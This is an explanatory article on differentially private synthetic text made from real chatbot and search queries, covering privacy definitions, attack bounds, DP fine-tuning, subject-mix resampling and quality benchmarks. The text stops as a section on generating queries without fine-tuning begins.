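# Differentially private synthetic text made from real user queries: what it costs in quality and what it protects

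## Why replace real user queries, and what does differential privacy promise?

Differentially private synthetic text is text that a language model writes to stand in for a collection of real documents, under a mathematical limit on how much any single real document can influence the result. Here, the documents are queries that people type into chatbots and search engines. Companies want to learn from them because real users do not behave like paid ones. In their survey of the field, *How to DP-fy Your Data*, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) expect contractors who talk to an AI assistant for a research dataset to be more articulate, more alike and more self-censored than real users.

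A language model, called the generator, writes synthetic queries to replace the real ones that users typed. The finished set of synthetic queries is called the release. Annotators, model trainers or outsiders work with the release and never see the real queries. Differential privacy (DP), which limits how much the release can reveal about any one person's data, comes from work that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published in 2006. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) lists Google, Apple, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau among the adopters of DP.

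### From the chat window to the trained model

In one query from a public dataset, a user pastes in a medical report and asks the chatbot to find the date of service and the name of the provider. The query may later become training material. *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (Yu, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happens.

The company collects queries and gives them to human annotators. For supervised fine-tuning, an annotator writes a good answer to the query, and the model learns to imitate it. For reinforcement learning from human feedback, the annotator compares several answers to the same query. A second model learns to predict such preferences, and the chatbot is then trained to produce answers that this model scores highly. Both methods require someone to read the query before training begins. This is ordinary practice. Cox (2026) reported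 in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts and acknowledges that sensitive details can get past its filtering.

The other exposure happens once the model is in use. Language models memorise parts of their training data and sometimes reproduce them, so a phone number from one person's query can turn up in a stranger's conversation.

Researchers had studied memorisation for years, but Yu and colleagues believe they were the first to discuss the privacy risk from annotators, who read the queries before the chatbot is trained. A company can train its chatbot on the real queries with DP, adding noise so that no single query has much influence on the model. This addresses memorisation, but it does not stop annotators from reading the queries, and neither does keeping the dataset inside the company. Yu and colleagues therefore applied DP earlier.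 They fine-tuned a generator on the real queries with DP, which caps each query's influence and adds noise, and proposed using only the generator's synthetic queries for annotation and chatbot training. The company still holds the original queries, and the generator still trains on them.

### How much private matter there is

To find out what such queries contain, Yu and colleagues checked a public sample from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two models and say which answer they prefer. Its operators published 33,000 of these conversations after making, by their own account, their best efforts to remove every conversation containing personal information. Yu and colleagues kept only the users' side, dropped duplicates and very short queries, and had 12,472 left. They then prompted GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, to flag six kinds of text: full names of real people, identifiers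 such as phone numbers and email addresses, specific places, organisations, job titles, and specific dates or times.

The model flagged more than 6,000 pieces of text, and over a fifth of the queries contained at least one. Many of the flags were wrong. For example, the model flagged characters from *The Great Gatsby* and a chief executive in a news story, although its instructions excluded fiction and news. The researchers therefore checked 150 flagged pieces from each category by hand. They confirmed 20.7% of the names and 41.3% of the job titles, with the other four categories in between. Even the lowest of these rates, applied to 6,000 flags, gives about 1,240 sensitive pieces, which is consistent with the paper's figure of at least a thousand.

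That figure could be too high or too low. A job title alone identifies nobody, and the authors judged the cases themselves using a short guideline. But the hand check could only remove false alarms, not find what GPT-3.5-Turbo had missed, and the data had already been cleaned. In one confirmed case, a person asking for a profile summary lists their current employer, their city and nineteen years of promotions at a previous company, which is probably enough for a colleague to identify them.

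### Why removing names and numbers is not enough

Cleaning the queries more thoroughly doesn't fully solve the privacy problem. Human cleaners have to read the queries, which is part of the problem, and software misses some personal information. In a 2023 test by Bubeck and colleagues, which Yu and colleagues cite, GPT-4 far surpassed the existing tools but still missed some personal information in more than 20% of the documents. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4 and presumably miss less.

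Even a perfect detector of identifiers would not fully protect users, because a text can reveal its writer without containing any. In one of the best-known cases, AOL released anonymised search logs, and the *New York Times* traced them back to a person. Dong and colleagues cite this case alongside the film ratings that Netflix published for a contest, which two researchers also de-anonymised. Both attacks took skill and patience at the time.

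AI agents have made re-identification attacks easy to carry out. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the Netflix data in its sparsest form, where the attacker has the least information. The agents recovered 79.2% of the identities, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching method. The same agents also used redacted conversations between people and chatbots to arrive at specific individuals, by combining cues that identify nobody on their own and checking them against public evidence.

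*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) comes to a similar conclusion about online profiles. In its test, a language model removes everything that directly identifies the owners of profiles whose identities are known. An agent with a description of the person and a web search tool can then find them without human help. People who take care to hide may leave fewer traces elsewhere than people who post under their own names. The test could therefore overstate the danger to them, but most chatbot users do not take that care.

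Synthetic text can have these problems too, because a generator that has memorised a real query can output it or something very close to it. Ponomareva and colleagues call the belief that synthetic text is inherently private a common and dangerous misconception. Protection therefore needs a limit that does not depend on recognising what is sensitive or on guessing what else an attacker knows.

### The definition

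DP supplies such a limit by comparing two situations. In one, the collection of real queries D includes a certain query. In the other, the collection D′ is the same except that this query is missing. Let M be a randomised procedure, for instance the whole process that turns real queries into a release. M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every such pair of collections, taken in either order, and for every set S of possible outputs,

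Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The presence of one query can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. This factor is about 1.1 when ε = 0.1, 2.7 when ε = 1, and 400 when ε = 6. Practitioners usually set δ below one divided by the number of records; Yu and colleagues chose 5 × 10⁻⁷ for 180,000 queries. Together, ε and δ form the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger protection. Ponomareva and colleagues describe an ε under one as strong and values below ten as reasonable.

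A procedure must use randomness to meet the definition, unless it ignores the data. The simplest useful example is publishing a count, such as how many queries in a company's collection concern divorce. One query changes that count by at most one, so the company can add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation given by a standard formula, σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 5 × 10⁻⁷, the standard deviation is about 11. Noise of this size barely changes a count of 4,000, but it obscures a count of 3 and hides whether a particular person is among the three.

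*An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) explains the promise of DP as a limit on the additional risk that a secret comes out. DP limits what a release reveals because a given query was in the collection. The limit holds in the worst case, against an attacker who knows all the other queries and has unlimited computing power. If a release shows that many people in some town worry about their drinking water, a reader still learns something about every resident, including those who never typed a query. DP is not designed to prevent that.

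### Neighbours and the privacy unit

Neighbouring datasets differ in one unit, so what DP protects depends on what counts as a unit. Yu and colleagues use a single query. This protects each query individually, but the protection is weaker for information that one user repeats across many queries or that several users share. User-level DP treats everything one user wrote as a single unit and needs more noise, or more users, for the same ε. Some applications need even larger units, such as all the patients of one hospital, while others accept smaller ones, such as one user's activity in one month.

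Even a user-level guarantee usually applies to an account rather than a person. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of someone with two accounts in a system that offers ε = 1 per account, whose effective ε is about 2. So the protection weakens gradually when the protected unit is slightly wrong.

The guarantee also depends on how neighbouring collections differ. Under the add-or-remove convention, one collection has one more unit than the other. Under the replace-one convention, one unit is swapped for a different one, which amounts to a removal plus an addition, so a guarantee with the same ε is roughly twice as strong. Two companies that both announce ε = 3 may therefore be promising quite different things, and a reader needs to know the unit and the convention before comparing their guarantees.

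### Composition and post-processing

Each additional procedure run on the real data uses up more of the privacy budget. If one procedure satisfies (ε₁, δ₁)-DP and another satisfies (ε₂, δ₂)-DP on the same data, then together they satisfy (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-DP. If the procedures run on separate parts of the data, the combined guarantee is the weakest of the individual ones. These are called composition rules.

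Plain addition is wasteful for model training, which goes back to the data hundreds or thousands of times. A tighter theorem, advanced composition, bounds the total ε of k steps by

√(2k ln(1/δ′)) · ε + k · ε · (e^ε − 1),

at the price of a further δ′ on top of the summed δs. For 1,000 steps with ε = 0.01 each, addition gives a total of 10. The theorem gives about 1.8 with δ′ = 10⁻⁶. Software known as privacy accountants goes further still and tracks the loss numerically, step by step. Yu and colleagues used an accountant to compose the two stages of their method. Fine-tuning the generator cost ε = 5.94, and a second, much cheaper look at the real queries brought the total to 5.98. In a stricter version the total was 2.91.

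Anything computed from a DP output without going back to the real data keeps the same (ε, δ) guarantee, because the definition already covers every function of that output. This property, called post-processing, makes synthetic text convenient to release. Annotators can read it, trainers can train on it for as long as they like, and outsiders can download it, and the original guarantee still holds for all of these uses together. Sampling from a DP generator is also post-processing, so Yu and colleagues could draw a million synthetic queries from each of their generators with no additional privacy loss.

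### What an attacker can gain

The success rate of an attack is easier for most people to judge than an ε of 2.91. In an attack called membership inference, the attacker has the text of a query and a copy of the release, and tries to tell whether the query was among the real ones. The attacker's false-positive rate (FPR) is the chance of answering "present" when the query was absent, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the chance of answering "present" when it was there. Membership inference serves as the yardstick because it is easier than reconstructing a query from the release, and anyone who could do that could also tell that the query had been in the data.

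The limit follows from the definition in two steps. Let S be the set of releases on which the attacker answers "present". The inequality above then becomes

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

Now apply it to the releases on which the attacker answers "absent", with the two collections exchanged. This gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ, and rearranging yields

TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − FPR).

The true-positive rate can be no higher than the smaller of the two. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) use this form of the limit in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*. The table gives the limit for an ε of 1 and for the two totals from Yu and colleagues, all with δ = 5 × 10⁻⁷.

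| False-positive rate | Highest TPR, ε = 1 | Highest TPR, ε = 2.91 | Highest TPR, ε = 5.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 1.8% | 39.5% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 18.4% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 27% | 95.1% | 99.8% |

An attacker who accepts a 1% false-alarm rate can thus detect at most about 18% of the queries that were present when ε is 2.91. When ε is 5.98, the limit is 99.7%, which is almost no limit. The privacy budget ε only roughly doubles, but the factor e^ε rises from 18 to 395.

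By Bayes' rule, and ignoring δ, the release can multiply an attacker's odds that a query was present by at most the same factor, e^ε. An attacker who initially puts the chance at 0.1% can raise that estimate to at most 1.8% for ε = 2.91. For ε = 5.98 the limit is 28%, which is a large increase but still leaves the query more likely absent than present.

### Why a single pair is a loose summary

The 99.7% figure is alarming in large part because it relies on a single (ε, δ) pair. Taken at face value, it would mean that an ε of 5.98 gives almost no protection, and many published systems run at about that level. But a real mechanism satisfies many pairs at once, one ε for every δ. Someone who knows only one pair has to allow for the worst mechanism that could have produced it, while full accounting keeps the entire curve of true-positive against false-positive rates.

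A single (ε, δ) pair can give a much weaker bound on an attacker's success than full privacy accounting does. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) compares the two using the settings with which De and colleagues trained an image classifier under DP in 2022. At a false-positive rate of 10%, full accounting limits the attacker's true-positive rate to 61%, while the single pair at δ = 10⁻⁵ allows 99.95% for the same training run. Single pairs can also mislead readers who compare systems, since a mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

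For example, the US Census Bureau reported ε = 19.61 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for its 2020 redistricting data, and critics asked whether such a large ε protected anyone. Terada and colleagues analysed the guarantee from which the Bureau had derived these figures. At a false-positive rate of 1%, that guarantee restricts an attacker as much as ε = 4.25 with δ = 0 would. It limits the attacker's true-positive rate to about 70%, whereas the published figures permit practically 100%. A 70% limit is still high, so the critics had a point, but the protection is stronger than the published ε suggests.

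Dong and colleagues introduced Gaussian DP, which summarises the curve with one number, μ. It requires that finding out whether a record was in the data be at least as hard as telling whether a single random draw came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with variance 1. This means that TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Gomez and colleagues found that this limit fits the DP training runs they examined almost exactly.

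A limit calculated from ε and δ alone can be much looser than the exact limit. For a procedure that only adds Gaussian noise, with ε = 5.98 and δ = 5 × 10⁻⁷, μ is about 1.16. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the true-positive rate can then be at most roughly 12%, whereas the table gives a limit of 99.7%. The 12% is not a guarantee for the generator that Yu and colleagues trained, because DP fine-tuning also draws random batches of queries.

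People also worry about privacy risks other than membership inference. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) proved in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* that the same form of bound applies to picking a person out of the data, guessing an attribute and reconstructing a record. They also proved that older conversions from ε overstated all three risks. *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, an interview with two of the researchers from SYNTHIA, a European project on synthetic health data, gives an example with Gaussian noise where the standard conversion indicates a risk of 99% and the true maximum is 26%.

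None of this helps an outsider who lacks the curve. Computing it requires the noise level, the sampling rate and the number of training steps. If a company publishes only one (ε, δ) pair, its users have only the loose limit.

### Proved limits and measured leakage

All of these percentages are upper limits. A theorem rules out any attack that does better, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, but it doesn't show how well an actual attacker would do. In an audit, researchers attack their own system and record how much they can extract. If an attack succeeds, the system leaks at least that much, so the true leakage lies somewhere between this lower limit and the theorem's upper limit. A failed attack establishes very little, since a cleverer one may succeed.

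Yu and colleagues ran a small audit of this kind. They invented six queries, called canaries, each containing a fake phone number or address, and planted them among the real ones. Two canaries appeared once, two appeared ten times and two a hundred times. After training, they compared each canary with variants that had the same wording but a different number or address, and ranked all 10,000 by how well the model predicted them. They also generated 100,000 synthetic queries and searched them for the fake numbers and addresses, and they prompted the model with the words just before each one.

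The model without DP had memorised the canaries. One that had appeared once ranked 50th out of 10,000, and those that had appeared ten or a hundred times ranked first. Given the preceding words, the model completed all four of the repeated secrets, and it printed three of them unprompted. The models with DP, at ε = 2.86 and ε = 5.94, printed none. Their ranks for canaries that had appeared once were 4,142 and 3,566. Chance would give about 3,300 on average, because the paper reports the better of two ranks. For canaries repeated a hundred times, the ranks fell to 806 and 698. This may reflect slight memorisation, but chance alone would produce a rank as low as 698 about one time in seven, and two canaries per setting are too few to tell.

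The repeated canaries also show that measured protection can be much stronger than the proven guarantee. When the privacy unit is a single query, the ε that applies to a secret grows in proportion to the number of copies. For a hundred copies at ε = 5.94, it reaches 594, which is too high to rule out any leak, yet the model did not reveal the secret. SYNTHIA describes a similar pattern in empirical tests generally, with ε values as high as 100 often protecting well against practical attacks.

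The proven upper limits on leakage are about as tight as they can be for an attacker who can choose the entire training set. Gomez and colleagues point to audits that allow this, often with bizarre training sets, in which the measured leakage comes very close to the limits that privacy accountants compute. Ordinary attackers do worse because they cannot design the data, and if the provider keeps the generator private, they see only the released text. How much worse they do depends on circumstances that may change and that no theorem covers.

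Audits can also measure risks that the proof does not cover. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend them for measuring the risk to a person who contributed ten records when the guarantee covers only one. Audits can also reveal mistakes. If an audit's lower limit is above the proved upper limit by more than statistical error would explain, the proof does not describe the code that ran.

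## How does a privately fine-tuned model write replacement queries?

After fine-tuning their generator with differential privacy, Yu and colleagues use it to write a million synthetic queries, then select a subset whose mix of subjects resembles that of the real queries.

### What happens in one training step

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. In ordinary fine-tuning, a program runs a real query through the model and measures how badly the model predicted each token. It then computes a gradient, which has one number for each trainable weight and gives the direction of change that would worsen the predictions fastest. The program moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction.

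DP fine-tuning limits how far any one query can move the weights. The usual algorithm is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. As Ponomareva and colleagues set it out, each step runs as follows:

1. Draw a random batch from the N real queries, giving each query a chance of B/N to enter, so that a batch holds about B queries.
2. Compute a separate gradient g for every query in the batch.
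3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C, by dividing it by max(1, ‖g‖/C).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum.
5. Divide the result by B and move the weights against it.

Yu and colleagues used B = 4,096 and C = 0.5, with σ = 0.81 for the weaker of their two guarantees. These settings shrink a gradient of length 2 to a quarter of its size and leave one of length 0.3 unchanged. No query can shift the sum by more than 0.5, and noise with a standard deviation of about 0.4 in every coordinate obscures a shift of that size. The noise obscures a pattern that many queries share much less, because 4,096 clipped gradients pointing the same way would add up to a length of 2,048.

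A low clipping length C removes much of what the model could learn from the queries, and it favours short queries, since long ones tend to have larger gradients. Raising C reduces both effects but requires proportionally more noise. Clipping also helps determine the privacy unit. If the program splits a long text into two training examples, it clips each one separately, so the guarantee covers each part rather than the whole text.

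Yu and colleagues used a variant called DP-Adam. Adam is a common training algorithm that adjusts the step for each weight using running averages of past gradients. DP-Adam uses only the noisy gradients, so by the post-processing property of differential privacy, it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

Large batches matter much more under DP than in ordinary training. The program adds noise once per batch and then divides by the batch size, so a larger batch dilutes the noise. A larger batch also gives each query more chances to take part, which requires a higher σ, but σ grows more slowly than the batch size. At ε = 4, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Privacy-Preserving Text Data via Finetuning without Finetuning Billion-Scale LLMs*, needed σ = 0.56 for batches of 256 queries and σ = 1.47 for batches of 4,096, which leaves the larger batch with about a sixth of the noise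 after the division. Large batches take more computation, especially under DP, because the program needs a separate gradient for each query before it can clip, whereas standard software computes one for the whole batch. Yu and colleagues ran their experiments on 32 high-end graphics processors.

### How the steps add up to ε

With 180,000 queries and batches of 4,096, ten passes through the data take about 440 steps. Each query has a 2.3% chance of entering any batch, so it takes part in about ten steps, and an attacker doesn't know which ones. Because of this uncertainty, each step causes much less privacy loss than it would if every query took part every time. This effect, called privacy amplification by sampling, holds only if the program draws its batches at random.

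The privacy accountant compares the probability of a noisy sum when the query is in the data with its probability when the query is missing. For each step, it computes how the logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities is distributed. It then combines the distributions over all 440 steps and finds the smallest ε that the chosen δ permits. For Yu and colleagues, raising the noise level σ by 37%, from 0.81 to 1.11, cut ε by about half, from 5.94 to 2.86. The guarantee covers the model's weights after every step.

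These ε totals leave out the privacy loss from tuning. Yu and colleagues tried several batch sizes, learning rates and clipping lengths on the real queries, and each trial used that data again. They call the extra loss modest. They also repeated the search on public text and found the same settings, except that the best clipping length was 1.0 instead of 0.5. A company could therefore probably tune on public text and lose little quality.

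### Large models and small adapters

The basic method predates chatbot queries. Yue, Inan and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Text Generation with Differential Privacy*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 1.9 million Yelp reviews at ε = 4. They put a label such as "Business Type: Bar | Review Stars: 5.0" before each review. To generate synthetic reviews, they gave the model a label and let it continue.

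They then trained a classifier on 100,000 synthetic reviews to predict the number of stars. With DP, it was right for 66.6% of real reviews when the smallest GPT-2 wrote the training text, and for 69.4% when the largest did. Without DP, the smallest model reached 68.9%, slightly below the largest with DP, and the largest reached 70.9%. A classifier trained on the real reviews reached 73.3%. Most of the gap between 69.4% and 73.3% did not come from the noise, since the largest model was still 2.4 points short without DP.

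Yu and colleagues also found that a larger model did better with chatbot queries. A generator with 13 billion weights at ε = 2.86 produced text slightly closer to the real queries than one with 7 billion weights at ε = 5.94. A large model has already learned grammar, common subjects and the usual forms of a request in pretraining, so it needs the private data only to learn which of them the users prefer. A noisy signal can be enough for that.

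However, the noise affects every trained weight. In *Harnessing large-language models to generate private synthetic text*, Kurakin, Ponomareva and colleagues (2023) therefore used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) on an 8-billion-weight model. LoRA freezes the original weights and adds small trainable matrices beside them, in this case with about 20 million weights. It improved classifiers trained on the synthetic text by up to 11 percentage points over full fine-tuning. Without DP, full fine-tuning often works better.

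Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their generator, Meta's open model LLaMA 13B, with LoRA, which reduces the number of weights to train. The model's attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, contain matrices of 5,120 × 5,120 numbers. Training one directly would adjust about 26 million numbers. LoRA instead trains a 5,120 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 5,120 matrix, 81,920 numbers in total, and adds their product to the original matrix. The whole model then has 13.1 million trainable weights, about 0.1% of the total.

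With σ = 0.81 and C = 0.5, the noise vector over LoRA's 13.1 million weights has a length of about 1,470, compared with about 46,000 over all 13 billion weights. The sum of the clipped gradients has a length of at most 2,048 in both cases. These lengths overstate the disadvantage of full fine-tuning, because the noise spreads evenly over all directions while the gradients of many queries reinforce one another along a few. When Tan and colleagues compared the two approaches on a 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 at ε = 4, LoRA gave better synthetic chatbot queries, but full fine-tuning gave better synthetic medical abstracts.

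Pretraining also creates a gap in the guarantee, which covers only the fine-tuning data. Kurakin and colleagues found that GPT-2 had been pretrained without DP on some of the texts that earlier studies treated as private. They removed from their own model's pretraining data every sequence of 50 or more tokens that also appeared in their test datasets. Yu and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing LLaMA, whose pretraining data Meta had collected before users typed the queries.

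### From 180,000 real queries to a million synthetic ones

The real queries came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset of a million conversations between people and chatbots from April to August 2023. Yu and colleagues took the user's first message from each conversation and kept the English ones, about 780,000. They dropped conversations that OpenAI's moderation software had flagged or in which the dataset's publishers had redacted names. They also removed exact duplicates and queries that shared ten consecutive words or tokens with an earlier query.

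About 200,000 queries remained, and the team used 180,000 of them for training. The DP guarantee applies to this cleaned set but does not automatically extend to the raw collection, because the presence of one query could affect whether the cleaning removed another. The team also looked through the queries by hand and removed more than 16,000 requests built on two templates about the chemical industry. Reading queries by hand does no harm with a public dataset, but a company that wants nobody to read its users' queries would need another way to find such requests.

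Unlike Yelp reviews, the queries have no labels, so the fine-tuned generator writes each synthetic query without a prompt. It assigns a probability to every possible first token, draws one at random using those probabilities, and repeats this for each later token until the query ends. Yu and colleagues excluded the least likely tokens, which together hold 5% of the probability, and otherwise left the probabilities unchanged. When they made the choices more predictable, the synthetic queries resembled the real ones much less.

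### Matching the mix of subjects

A generator trained with noise gets the proportions wrong. It may write too few programming questions and too many fragments that no user would type. Yu and colleagues correct this by selecting from the million synthetic queries in five steps:

1. Turn every synthetic and every real query into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
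2. Group the synthetic queries into K clusters. This uses only DP output and costs no privacy.
3. For each real query, find the nearest cluster centre and add one vote to that cluster.
4. Add Gaussian noise to every cluster's count of votes.
5. From each cluster, draw synthetic queries at random in proportion to its noisy count, treating negative counts as zero.

If the target is 180,000 synthetic queries, the same as the number of real ones, each cluster contributes as many as its noisy count. Suppose a cluster of Python questions contains 900 real queries and the noise lowers the count to 893. The selection then includes 893 synthetic queries from that cluster. If 3,000 of the generator's million queries fell into the cluster, a random sample of 180,000 would include only about 540 of them.

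Noise matters more when there are more clusters. With K = 1,000, a cluster receives 180 votes on average, so noise with a standard deviation of 10 is an error of about 6%. With K = 2,000, the average falls to 90 votes but the noise stays at 10, because each real query still adds only one vote. The typical error therefore doubles to 11%. Summed over all clusters, the errors come to about 8,000 of the 180,000 votes with 1,000 clusters and 16,000 with 2,000. Too few clusters also cause problems, because if one cluster mixes Python questions with recipes, its vote count can't be used to correct the balance between them. Yu and colleagues tried values of K from 100 to 2,000 and settled on 1,000. As K increased, the match to the real queries improved at first, then levelled off or declined.

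Noise distorts the counts of small clusters most. A subject with ten real queries has a count no larger than the typical noise, so the selection may include twice as many queries on it as it should, or none. A cluster with no real votes still has an even chance of a positive noisy count, so a few bad queries get through. The selection mostly removes queries like those in the cluster with the fewest votes, which contained garbled Thai, a Chinese phrase and a bare pair of hash signs, although the generator had trained only on English queries. The cluster with the most votes contained requests for Python code.

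The procedure also needs far more synthetic queries than it keeps, because it stops if a cluster has too few to meet its quota. Yu and colleagues needed about 574,000 at ε ≈ 6 and 743,000 at ε ≈ 3 to select 180,000. By the noisy counts, the subject most underrepresented in the generator's output was therefore about 3.2 times as common among the real queries as among the synthetic ones at ε ≈ 6, and 4.1 times as common at ε ≈ 3.

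### Why the selection costs almost no privacy

The standard formula for a noisy count gives ε = 0.54 at δ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ for votes with a noise of 10. Fine-tuning has an ε of 5.94, and the total for both steps is only 5.98, less than their sum of 6.48.

The total is lower because random losses partly cancel. When several results are released with independent Gaussian noise, their μ values in Gaussian DP combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. For the votes, μ is 1/10 (the largest change one query can cause, divided by the standard deviation of the noise). The fine-tuning is roughly equivalent to a single Gaussian release with μ = 1.16. Together they give √(1.16² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.164, which raises ε by two or three hundredths. The accountant, which analyses the actual fine-tuning procedure instead of this approximation, gives a rise of 0.04. For the stricter generator, ε rises from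 2.86 to 2.91.

The selection requires a larger increase in fine-tuning noise when the privacy budget is small. Tan and colleagues, who also release a histogram with noise of 10, kept the total ε fixed by adding noise to the fine-tuning. They had to raise σ only from 1.47 to 1.48 at ε = 4, but from 4.58 to 5.08 at ε = 1, an increase of 11%.

### How close the synthetic queries come

Yu and colleagues used MAUVE to measure how closely the synthetic text matched the real text. The embedding-based version of this score pools both collections, groups the texts into clusters (500 in this case), and records the share of each collection in each cluster, giving two histograms, P and Q. MAUVE then compares each histogram with mixtures R = λP + (1 − λ)Q using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution approximates another. Each λ between 0 and 1 gives a point with the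 coordinates e^(−c·KL(Q‖R)) and e^(−c·KL(P‖R)), where c is a scaling constant. The score is the area under the curve through these points. It falls when the synthetic text contains things that are rare in the real text or lacks things that are common there.

Yu and colleagues computed a second version from the frequencies of single words. For comparison, they scored FLAN, a public collection of instructions that researchers had made from classic language-processing tasks.

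| Text compared with the real queries | MAUVE, embeddings | MAUVE, single words |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN instructions | 0.124 | 0.191 |
| Synthetic, ε = 2.86, no resampling | 0.893 | 0.932 |
| Synthetic, ε = 2.91, resampled | 0.967 | 0.958 |
| Synthetic, ε = 5.94, no resampling | 0.912 | 0.942 |
| Synthetic, ε = 5.98, resampled | 0.975 | 0.961 |
| Synthetic without DP, no resampling | 0.991 | 0.983 |
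| Synthetic without DP, resampled | 0.999 | 0.989 |

Resampled queries at ε = 2.91 match the real ones better than unselected queries at ε = 5.94, so resampling improves the score more than doubling the privacy budget does. FLAN's low score suggests that public instructions are a poor substitute for what users type.

The embedding scores somewhat overstate how well the method works, because resampling matches histograms of embedding clusters and MAUVE then compares the same kind of histogram. The single-word scores, which do not have this problem, also improve, but by less. At ε ≈ 4 and with a smaller generator, resampling raised the embedding score for other kinds of text too, from 0.647 to 0.825 for film reviews and from 0.594 to 0.811 for medical abstracts. These scores are comparable only within one set-up, since they depend on the sample size, the embedding model and c.

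MAUVE does not measure how useful the text is for training. Tan and colleagues found in experiments with medical abstracts that the generator with the highest MAUVE score did not produce the best training text. Yu and colleagues, however, found that resampling improved the answers of chatbots trained on the synthetic queries.

### Smaller and newer generators

Many organisations can't fine-tune a model with 13 billion weights under DP. Tan and colleagues' system, CTCL, uses a generator with only 140 million weights and compensates for its small size with more preparation on public data.

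A small language model described public documents by type, keywords, tone and similar features. The generator was trained on the resulting 430 million pairs of descriptions and documents to write a document that fits a description. Separately, six million Wikipedia pages were grouped into 1,300 topics, and each topic was given ten keywords.

CTCL assigns each private text to its nearest topic and releases a noisy count of the texts in each topic. It then fine-tunes the generator with DP to write each private text from its topic's ten keywords. The fine-tuned generator produces as many synthetic texts on each topic as the noisy counts indicate. CTCL thus uses its counts to decide what to generate, whereas Yu and colleagues use their histogram to discard queries after generating them.

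Keywords and training on public pairs both helped. Tan and colleagues trained a model on the synthetic text and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of likely candidates for the next word, so lower is better. At ε = 1, perplexity was 573 when the text came from a generator of the same size with neither addition. Keywords lowered it to 292, and adding the public training lowered it to 126. Without DP, the public training made almost no difference, so its main benefit is to make the generator robust to the noise that DP adds.

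Tan and colleagues also tested CTCL on the 180,000 chatbot queries. They trained a very small language model on each synthetic set and measured how often it correctly predicted the next word in real queries.

| What the small model trained on | No DP | ε = 4 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real queries | 28.9% | 13.3% | 10.3% |
| Synthetic, small GPT-2 | 26.1% | 18.8% | 16.0% |
| Synthetic, small GPT-2, resampled | 26.8% | 18.7% | 15.9% |
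| Synthetic, CTCL | 22.5% | 19.6% | 19.2% |
| Synthetic, GPT-2 XL, all weights trained | 26.6% | 19.6% | 19.2% |
| Synthetic, GPT-2 XL with LoRA | 28.5% | 22.9% | 22.8% |

CTCL performs as well as a fully fine-tuned model with more than ten times as many weights, and its performance barely drops when ε is lowered from 4 to 1. But the large model with LoRA scores more than three points higher at both privacy budgets, even though Tan and colleagues trained it with batches of only 256 to save computation. CTCL's best achievable quality is also limited, because without any noise it does worse than the small GPT-2. It therefore suits organisations that lack the hardware for a large model. LoRA still requires that hardware, because training runs computations through the whole model.

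Yu and colleagues' resampling did not help the small GPT-2 with DP in this test, though it slightly improved results for another small generator. Choosing the right mix of subjects cannot fix the wording of individual queries, and next-word prediction depends heavily on wording.

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce each training text exactly, but a generator of synthetic text only needs to write similar ones. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest that using reinforcement learning to reward good synthetic examples might work better. *DP-RFT* (2026) takes this approach, using reinforcement fine-tuning under DP.

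The most sceptical recent evidence concerns whether synthetic text preserves facts. In *ContinuousBench*, Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) argue that older tests were too easy, because modern models can judge the sentiment of a film review without further training. They add that MAUVE scores can improve when synthetic text copies only the style of the original. Their benchmark uses texts about invented creatures and recent news articles, with questions that a model cannot answer without having learned from those texts. Hundreds of separate records support each answer, so DP should not have to suppress it. The same base model generates the synthetic text and then trains on it, which rules out help from a stronger model.

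Synthetic text made without DP passed on much of the knowledge, but the leading DP methods generally failed to, even at ε = 100. An ε that large guarantees almost no privacy, so a strict budget cannot explain the failure. Clipping may be part of the reason, since it applies at any ε. The benchmark did not test chatbot queries, and a company that wants typical questions for its annotators may not need new facts. But if hundreds of users ask about a fault in a new product, the synthetic queries could reproduce the tone of their complaints but omit the product's name.

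## Can replacement queries be written without training on the real ones?

DP fine-tuning requires access to the generator's weights, and the companies behind the strongest closed models don't release theirs. In *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2024) knew of none that offered DP fine-tuning as a service.

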